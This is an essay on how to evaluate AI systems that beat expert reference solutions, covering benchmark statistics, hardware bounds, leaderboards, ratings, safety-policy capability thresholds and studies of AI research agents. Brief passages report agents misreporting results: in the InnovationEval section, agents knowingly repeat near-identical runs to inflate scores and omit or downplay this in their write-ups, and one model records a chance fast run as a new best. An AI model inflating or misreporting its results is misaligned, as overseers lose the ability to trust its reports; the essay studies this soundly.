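The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 100 tasks came from 25 research projects, four from each, and a system always won or lost all four together, the benchmark would give only as much information as 25 independent tasks. The margin of error around a score of 86 percent would double to nearly 14 points. This is a minor problem for FrontierCS 2, since only a few of its tasks share a source.

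Other errors affect many tasks in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't reduce them. If the expert solutions are weak or the scorer is easy to exploit, a system could win 860 of 1,000 tasks, with a margin of error of only 2 percentage points, and the win rate would still be misleading.

Designers also don't choose tasks at random. They need tasks that a program can score, and FrontierCS 2 also needed papers whose authors had released working code. The margins of 7 and 14 points therefore apply at best to other tasks selected in the same way. The first FrontierCS accepted an algorithmic problem only if the expert had clearly beaten the best model, and a rule like that could lower a model's win rate by far more than 14 points.

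## What can be measured once systems pass the reference?

After the courier system beats the expert's 100 km, it can keep shortening its routes, and an uncapped score keeps rising. But an open-ended scored benchmark can saturate too, because routes can only get so short. If the shortest possible plan is 94 km and four systems produce plans of 94.1 to 94.4 km, all four are far ahead of the expert but hardly differ from one another.

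An open-ended benchmark can also saturate far from the optimum, if the systems differ by less than the noise in their results. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold on kernels for Arm processors. On a set of 24 kernels, the best combination's code was on average 1.56 times as fast as Arm's expert code. Eight of the other 13 combinations scored too close to the best to be distinguished from it. Timing the same code again changed the result by only 0.2 percent, but one agent's average varied by 4.5 percent from run to run. Most of the noise came from the agents, so more runs would reduce it. More runs could also show that one courier system is reliably 100 metres better than another, but no system could be much better than either.

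Random variation in measurements can produce new records even after real improvement has stopped. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's tests, describes a session in which the model had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code. The program's median running time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a single run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That run was 1.4 percent faster than the median, although the program had not changed.

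### Distance from a bound

Suppose a mathematician proves that no valid courier plan can be shorter than 94 km. The firm can then calculate each plan's *optimality gap*:

(length − bound) / bound

The expert's 100 km has a gap of 6.4 percent, and the system's 95 km has a gap of 1.1 percent. Neither gap is measured against the expert's result.

The gap is less informative when the bound is weaker. If the mathematician could prove only that every plan needs at least 90 km, the same two plans would have gaps of 11.1 and 5.6 percent, and the firm wouldn't know whether a plan 5 km shorter than the better one existed.

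For computer code, the hardware can supply the bound, as it did for the matrix multiplication on the H100. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks from NVIDIA, calculate a minimum running time for each task. The chip has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data to and from memory. It can do both at once, so the minimum is the longer of two times:

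- operations needed / most operations the chip can do per second
- bytes to move / most bytes the memory can transfer per second

One of the tasks, a step in a language model, has to move about 126 megabytes on a chip whose memory transfers 8 terabytes per second. That takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum running time for the task.

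Lin and colleagues turn the distance from this minimum into a score:

(baseline − bound) / ((system − bound) + (baseline − bound))

The baseline, an already well-optimised solution, scores 0.5, and a solution at the bound scores 1. With the expert's plan as the baseline and a bound of 94 km, the courier system would score 6 / (1 + 6), or 0.86. The logarithmic score described earlier also gives more credit near the optimum, but it has no upper limit.

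Across the benchmark, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. Once the baseline for a task is close to the bound, they regard the task as solved and stop evaluating new submissions.

Huang and colleagues calculated the same kind of limit for Arm processors. They divided the minimum time by the measured time, so code running at the hardware's limit would score 100 percent. Expert code from two widely used open-source libraries, ncnn and llama.cpp, scored 7 to 8 percent. The strongest agents scored two to three times as high. KleidiAI, a library that Arm's engineers tuned by hand, scored 43 percent, and no agent matched it on average.

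The best agent's code averaged 2.74 times the speed of the experts' code on the ncnn kernels and 0.70 times on the KleidiAI kernels. But 70 percent of KleidiAI's speed is roughly 30 percent of the hardware's limit, so the agent probably came closer to the limit on the KleidiAI kernels than on the ncnn kernels, where it beat the experts. These averages are rough because the KleidiAI comparison covers only six kernels, but they suggest that scores above 2 depend heavily on how far the libraries' code was from the hardware's limit.

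Such limits assume a perfect chip, so nobody knows how much closer to them a real program could get. *CANN Bench* (2026) uses a similar limit for another kind of AI chip, and it also assumes that the chip's units overlap their work perfectly and that starting a program takes no time.

A bound can also set the minimum time too high, for example when it is calculated for 32-bit numbers but the kernel may use 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore uses the 16-bit limit even though its tasks specify 32-bit data. Lin and colleagues' method considers the size of the data but not its content, so it can miss shortcuts that exploit repeated values. When a kernel beats the calculated minimum, they check the bound and look for an exploit of the scorer.

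People and AI systems can also believe in a bound that doesn't exist. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a hiring test at Anthropic in which candidates speed up a program for a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped partway because it concluded that the memory's speed ruled out any further gain. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. After Hume told the model what running time was possible, it found a trick to get around the obstacle.

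### References that move

Where no useful bound exists, designers can compare systems with the best known result and update it whenever someone does better. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) takes its references from TIS-100, a puzzle game in which players program a simulated computer with twelve processors, called nodes, that each hold at most 15 lines of code. The game counts the cycles a program takes and the nodes and instructions it uses, and fewer is better for all three.

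A faster program often needs more instructions, so most puzzles have no single best solution. Suppose players have found one program with 100 cycles, 5 nodes and 20 instructions, and another with 80, 7 and 30. A new program with 90, 6 and 25 sets no record on any single measure, but each old program is worse than it on at least one. The new program is therefore a new best trade-off, which Wincon calls a new frontier point.

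Players have been improving these programs on a public leaderboard for a decade. Wincon froze a copy of the leaderboard on 15 October 2026 and gave 16 models the game and its manual, but did not show them the leaderboard. Each model had one scored attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. A program counted only if it also passed 100,000 tests.

The models found 133 new frontier points on 18 puzzles, including three outright records for the fewest cycles. On average, though, they remained behind the players' records, with the best model scoring 78.0 on a scale where 100 means matching them. Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs. Those programs were therefore not optimal, but the players had the models' ideas to build on.

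Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved all 55 puzzles, so a pass rate could not have separated them. The frontier measure didn't clearly separate them either, since both found new points on 11 puzzles. Opus found more points in total, 72 against 32, while Astra came slightly closer to the records. The frontier measure was more useful for comparing lower-scoring systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 53 puzzles but found new points on only one, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52 and found new points on five.

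A moving reference makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Once the players' improvements are on the leaderboard, a model that finds new points on five puzzles next year may be better than one that found new points on 11 this year. Researchers can keep the frozen copy for comparisons over time, but later models may have learned from the programs published since. The updated leaderboard also contains ideas from AI systems, so it is no longer a purely human reference.

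Designers can also move the reference by giving people more time. Candidates had two hours for the hiring test, and Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within that limit, at about 1,790 cycles. After many hours in an improved scaffold, it got down to 1,363. According to Hume, the fastest program any person had submitted without a time limit was still well ahead of that. Newer models may have overtaken it since, but at the time designers could still measure Claude against people after the two-hour reference had stopped being useful.

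### Head-to-head ratings

The firm could also drop the expert altogether and compare AI systems with each other. It runs two planners on the same days' parcels and counts how often each produces the shorter routes. A rating formula turns the wins into points. In the Elo system used in chess, the expected chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If one planner beats another on 64 days out of 100, its rating should be about 100 points higher than the other's. With many planners, the firm finds the ratings that best fit all the results. This works no matter how far the planners are ahead of people. Chess programs have been better than any human player for years, and their developers still rank them by playing them against each other.

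These ratings can separate systems that are nearly equal on every other scale. A planner whose route is 100 metres shorter every day wins every day. But, as with ranks, the size of each win doesn't count, so a large lead in rating can be worth very little to the firm. If all the planners improve by the same amount, their ratings stay the same. The ratings also don't show how people compare with the systems unless people compete too, as they did in the AtCoder finals.

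A rating is also imprecise for a competitor with no close rivals. If a player beats everyone, the results show that she is the strongest but not by how much. Anthropic had a similar problem when it used a statistical model like FrontierCS 2's to put AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the estimate of its ability had a wide margin of error.

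### How fast a system improves

Two systems that reach equally good solutions may take very different amounts of time to do so. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, released in September 2026, measures that time on 29 machine-learning research tasks. An agent has 24 hours and may submit as many solutions as it likes. It sees a validation score after each submission, but a hidden test determines its result.

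The score on each task is 0 for a trivial baseline and typically 0.5 for a strong reference solution. On tasks with no best possible value and no natural zero, the formula with a baseline score of 0 is

u / (1 + u)

where u is the agent's improvement divided by the reference's. An agent that improves twice as much as the reference gets 0.67. The score can keep rising but never reaches 1, and it too flattens out: ten times the reference's improvement gives 0.91 and twenty times gives 0.95.

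Bespoke Labs then averages the score over the whole run, weighting each solution by how long it was the agent's best by validation score. Suppose that in a 24-hour run, one agent reaches 0.5 after two hours and never improves on it. Another has no solution for the first 12 hours, then reaches 0.7. The first agent averages 0.46 and the second 0.35, so the first ranks higher despite its worse final solution. This ranking suits a firm that puts each better planner into use at once, but not one that needs only the final planner.

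The ranking also depends on when the run ends. GPT-6 Astra often started strongly and had the better solutions for about the first three hours. Claude Fable 5.1 then overtook it, but because the time average includes its slower start, it did not take a narrow lead on that measure until about hour 22. With a two-hour limit, Astra would have ranked first.

Fast progress may also come from knowing the right idea at the start. On 22 of the tasks, Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in long runs into a one-sentence hint. In short runs, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.441 without the hint and 0.547 with it, compared with 0.592 after a full run. The hint therefore produced about 70 percent of the gain from a full run. A model whose training data contained the same idea would appear to do research faster.

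### Human hours as a unit

A 52-fold speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing whether an expert would need an afternoon or a year to reach a fourfold one. Anthropic therefore compares some results with the time a skilled person would need to achieve them. In one of its AI research tasks, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

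In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of 2.99. Some of its runs exceeded 4, the speed-up of the expert reference solution, so a best-of-k figure would have put it above the reference. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 16.5. Mythos Preview averaged 51.9 in April 2026, about 13 times as fast as the reference. The table shows the later models' results on this task and four others.

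| Task | Human time for a given result | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up language-model training | 4×: 4–8 hours | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Speed up a kernel (best run) | 4×: 1 hour; 200×: 8 hours; 300×: 40 hours | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | Score of 12: 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecast a time series | Error below 5.3: 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
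| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests: 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Human hours are easier to understand than speed-ups, but the two don't rise in proportion. On the kernel task, a person needs seven more hours to get from 4× to 200×, and another 32 to get from there to 300×. Mythos Preview's 51.9× on the training task therefore can't be converted into human hours by taking the four to eight hours a person needs to reach 4× and multiplying by 13. Anthropic gives no human time for any result above 4× on that task, so we know only that the model got further than a skilled person would in a working day.

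The conversion to human hours can also magnify the effect of a change in the test setup. Opus 4.6 reached 190× on the kernel task with the standard scaffold, just short of the result that takes a person eight hours. It reached 427× with an experimental scaffold, well past the result that takes a person 40 hours.

Passing the 40-hour mark on a few tasks does not establish a 40-hour time horizon. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that Mythos Preview had passed that mark on two of three tasks and concluded that its time horizon probably exceeded 40 hours. But a time horizon requires success half the time across many tasks, whereas the kernel result is the model's best run on one. All of these tasks also have an automatic score that the model can use to guide its work, which many 40-hour jobs lack.

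### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Anthropic designed these tasks to inform safety decisions. Its policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities, which in 2025 included fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A model that can do this job should be able to speed up a training program, so a model that fails such tasks probably can't do the job. But many models that are good at speeding up programs might still be unable to replace a researcher.

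The value of a result depends on how often each kind of model would pass. Suppose Anthropic starts with a 20 percent belief that a new model has the dangerous ability. The table shows what it should believe after one test:

| Test | Models with the ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Belief after a fail | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and well run | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
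| Hard but badly run | 50% | 40% | 17% | 24% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |

A model that fails a well-run test almost certainly lacks the ability, but a model that passes probably lacks it too. A low score is hardly reassuring if the developer tests so badly that even models with the ability often fail. Once nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the probability that a model has the ability.

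Anthropic described this asymmetry in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. On a set of small research tasks, it treated a score below 0.6 as strong evidence that a model could not do an entry-level researcher's work. A higher score would call for closer scrutiny but would not prove that the model could do the work. Opus 4 scored 0.355, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that the prompts, which it had tuned for the older model, might explain some of the difference.

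A low score therefore counts only if the model was tested at full ability. Opus 4.6's kernel result more than doubled with a different scaffold, and Opus 4.5 gave up on the hiring test until Hume told it that a better result was possible. To rule out an ability, a developer has to put as much effort into raising the model's score as someone who wanted to use that ability would.

The models passed most of the thresholds within a year. In May 2025 Opus 4 had already passed one on a data-cleaning task, succeeding in 33 percent of its runs when the threshold was 20 percent. Anthropic declared that test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. Opus 4.5 later passed the 4× threshold for training speed and the threshold on the small research tasks, where it scored 0.604. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had passed every threshold in the table except the compiler threshold.

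Anthropic still publishes these scores to compare its models, but it did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the policy's threshold. By then the threshold was also more demanding. A model would have to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

The company relied mainly on its own staff's experience, though outside organisations also tested the model. The official responsible for the policy judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, and the system card gives examples of the model's failures. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

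Anthropic also began to track how fast its models' estimated ability was rising on the common scale of models and benchmarks. The recent rise was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the comparison started. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. But a steeper rise up to Mythos Preview can at most reflect help from earlier models, so this method can't measure how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research.

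This evidence covers more of a researcher's job than a speed-up does, but outsiders can't check it as easily. Anthropic says it can't publish the details of the human advances, though it gave external reviewers more information. It acknowledges that the basis for its judgement is hard to explain to others, and it was less confident that the threshold had not been crossed than it had been for any earlier model.

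The newer figures also need interpretation. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds the estimate unclear. One straightforward reading is that the model is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. If that were true, Redwood Research would expect far faster AI progress than it does now.

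## Does beating the reference show the skill of an expert?

The courier system wrote a better planner than the expert did, but that doesn't make it better at her job. Before anyone could score a planner, someone at the firm had to notice that the routes were too long, choose total distance as the measure and write down the rules on loads and depots. The system received all of this. It also had a scorer that returned a distance within seconds, so it could check whether each change had helped.

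Suppose the firm had only complained that too many parcels arrive late. An expert might spend a day riding with a courier and find that most delays happen because customers aren't at home. Shorter routes would hardly help, so she might suggest letting customers choose a delivery time. If the firm did need a new route planner, she would have to judge whether the couriers could use it. They may refuse to follow the shortest route if it crosses the same busy junction six times.

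A score above the reference is evidence that a system found a better solution. To be a better practitioner, the system would also have to be good at choosing the problem, deciding what to measure, and judging whether a result is sound and usable. The benchmark's designers did those parts of the job, so even beating the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific programs gives little evidence of whether a system can do them.

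### When a better solution is enough

Often people need only the solution. Once the firm has checked that the 95 km planner obeys the rules and works on new days, the planner saves the couriers the same distance whether an expert designed it or a program found it by trying ten thousand variations. Many other valuable problems have solutions that anyone can check, for example by comparing a forecast with what happened or timing two programs that do the same calculation.

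Google researchers tried this approach in several sciences. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, their system for tasks that a computer can score. A language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model rewrites one of the programs it has produced so far. ERA chooses which program to rewrite by adding each program's rank to a bonus for programs it has rarely built on. If one line of changes stops producing improvements, the search can return to any earlier program. Scores level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

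One task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Dozens of expert teams send weekly forecasts to a hub coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combines them into a single forecast that has historically been the standard to beat. ERA's forecasts for the 2024–25 season had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast. But the teams forecast in real time, while ERA made its forecasts afterwards, using data available on 1 May 2025. If hospitals had corrected some of their early figures by then, ERA had more accurate data than the teams had.

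In another task, from genetics, a program has to remove technical differences between laboratories' measurements of gene activity in single cells without erasing the biological differences. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and the researchers tested them on the six datasets of a public leaderboard. The best program scored 14 percent higher than the best published method on the leaderboard. But the leaderboard had only 15 methods, and nearly 300 tools exist for the task, so this may not have been the best known result.

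The researchers ran ERA with 87 different ideas:

| Source of the idea | Ideas tried | Ideas that beat the whole leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| One existing method, or no advice | 11 | 6 |
| A combination of two of those 11 | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the literature | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

Most of the successful programs therefore built on methods that people had invented. ERA also beat the leaderboard without advice, but its solution resembled a published method.

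People did much of the other work too. They chose the tasks, kept the test data separate, filtered the AI tools' proposals and checked whether the programs followed the intended methods. They also altered the best program by hand to find out why it did so well. This was partly because it corrected the data with one published method before applying another.

Aygün and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had shown a system beating human performance on such a wide range of well-studied scientific problems. They distinguish this from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes. A model that forecasts next week's hospital admissions well may be useless for deciding whether closing schools would reduce them, but a hospital can still use the forecast to decide how many beds to prepare.

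### Code that works but isn't finished

Software projects offer a direct comparison, because people can review the same code that a computer has scored. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude did not see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38 percent of the time.

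METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
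| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests usually had a working main function, but the tests gave little information about the other faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the maintainers' average time. If that rough estimate is right, the agent had done most of the work on those tasks but had not completed any of them.

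Four passing submissions are a small sample, and the model is from early 2025. Both projects also have stricter standards than many others, and METR used a basic scaffold. The agent might have fixed some of the faults, such as missing documentation, if a reviewer had pointed them out and let it try again.

### Rewriting research software

Agents given more human guidance have produced software that scientists can use. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) describes eight projects in which people used AI agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research programs, mostly in biology. In one project, a single program replaced 15 quality-control tools for genetic data and cut the running time on a large dataset from 15 hours and 34 minutes to under 15 minutes, with equivalent numerical output.

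Agents did best when people could compare the result with something reliable, such as the old program's output. In seven of the eight projects, people designed these checks and decided whether the work had passed, and they could not rely on the agents' judgement that a task was complete. In the eighth, an agent sped up a simulation library with almost no human help after the first instruction.

A project in which agents rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, shows why the choice of check matters. The agents made the package two to twenty times as fast. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, early versions of two advanced methods gave plausible results but contained errors. In one, the agent had inverted a control parameter, and there was a separate bug in the calculation.

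The researchers found the bug by generating thousands of artificial datasets from known values. They ran the program on each one and recorded where the true value ranked among the program's estimates. If the program were correct, every rank would have been about equally common, but some came up far too often. Earlier checks against other results had missed the bug. An agent can use such a test as a scorer, but somebody first has to realise that plausible output isn't enough and build the test.

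A faster program also needs users. FastQC's developer declined to replace the program, another quality-control tool, with an agent's rewrite that ran three times as fast. The team then put the improvements into his original version, which became as fast as the rewrite. OpenAI warns in its summary of the projects that a separate rewrite needs an owner and a maintenance plan, or it may be abandoned.

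The projects can't show how often this kind of work succeeds, because the contributors described work they had completed. Li and colleagues did not replicate every result, and several of them work for OpenAI, which sells one of the agents. The evidence about what people still had to do is stronger, because the contributors had little reason to exaggerate their own part in a report on what agents can achieve.

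### Inventing a method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, requires an agent to invent a machine-learning method as good as one in a recent paper it hasn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The method to match was SDPO, a way of training a language model on its own mistakes. Each agent got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

On a linear scale where an older method scores 0 and SDPO scores 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35 on a generous assessment. But its method slowed training. When the researchers compared results after similar training times and left out gains that didn't come from the method, the model scored 0.15. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

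Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a better-looking result by luck. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them. If a colleague reported results this way, someone else would have to check every claim.

This task still had a goal and a measure, so the lack of a score can't explain the poor results. Slow feedback may be part of the reason, because an agent that has to train a model to test each idea can try far fewer ideas than one that gets a score in seconds. On *FrontierCS 2*, where agents beat published code more often than they did here, researchers had also built everything except the part the agents had to supply.

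The comparison was demanding, too, because Epoch AI chose a paper whose method had worked. Many researchers with the same assignment and budget might also have failed to find anything as good.

Results from newer models can't settle the question, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These models seem to have had trouble implementing the idea even when they knew it.

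### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question but no measure to improve. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is being used on data unlike its training data.

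An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power to write a paper answering each question. The original authors then graded the papers, in what Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*. On a scale from 1 to 6, one author gave a 2 and the other a 1, and both rejected the papers.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand underestimated this part of the agents' ability, expecting them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

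The agents' early ideas were also good and resembled the authors' first approaches. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them after weak results. In the tabular-data project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler ones. The reviewer called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

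Criticism didn't help much either. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An expert's judgement would have mattered most in deciding whether to start again, since nothing in the task measured whether a new direction was worth the time.

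Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have contributed to Fable 5's poor result on InnovationEval.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the authors had spent months on theirs. Nobody gave other researchers the same six days, so the result doesn't show that a typical researcher would have done better. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much AI progress depends on questions like these and how much on improving measures people have already chosen.

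### How reliable are the human judges?

Human review can also be a poor measure. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The second figure is higher because it is a share of accepted papers only, and the conference rejects most submissions. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts.

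Developers can turn this randomness into a best-of-k result by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. An accepted AI paper is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the rejections.

In a follow-up to the study of finished code, METR (2026) measured how much judges vary. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 percent of the human patches. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since the original decisions, but some of the rejections probably came from differences in personal judgement.

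METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches approved would get 50 percent. After the correction, approval rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true approval rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. The model in the example would get 62 percent at the low end of that range and 42 percent at the high end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The human patches had also gone through review before the projects accepted them, while the models had one attempt without feedback, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

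In the shadow evaluations, one author judged each paper. That author had already answered the question in another way and knew that an AI had written the paper. Some members of the core team had also argued publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. But neither rejection was close. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them. The reasons for the failures are less certain, and even the study's co-authors disagree on whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became too attached to early conclusions.

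### Do gains on scored tasks carry over?

Testing whether scores predict other abilities requires measuring both in the same models. METR has done this for five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Models with better test scores also tended to write code that maintainers were more willing to accept, and both measures rose over that period. Approval rose more slowly than test scores, with a gap of 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this gap is weak. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than test scores.

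Models with similar scores can still differ in ways that matter to a maintainer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on about the same number of tasks, but the reviewers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in style and in how well it followed the projects' standards.

The gap looks larger in research. An OpenAI system that used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 beat every human finalist at AtCoder in 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol got at most 35 percent of the gain on InnovationEval and repeated Opus 4.8's failures in the shadow evaluation. The comparison isn't exact, because the contest system had extra software and computing power. Still, someone who had seen only the AtCoder result would probably have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do better at research.

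None of this shows that newer models would fail in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already old when METR published its follow-up, and Anthropic has released Opus 5 and 5.5 since Opus 4.8. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. Such tests are hard to repeat, because a question stops being new once its answer appears in training data, and each new question needs experts willing to spend days grading the results.

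Better models can also help the experts themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But METR had chosen the script and the measure for them. A similar trial on an open research question, with reviewers who didn't know which model each person had used, could show whether the newer model also helps with research that can't be scored automatically.
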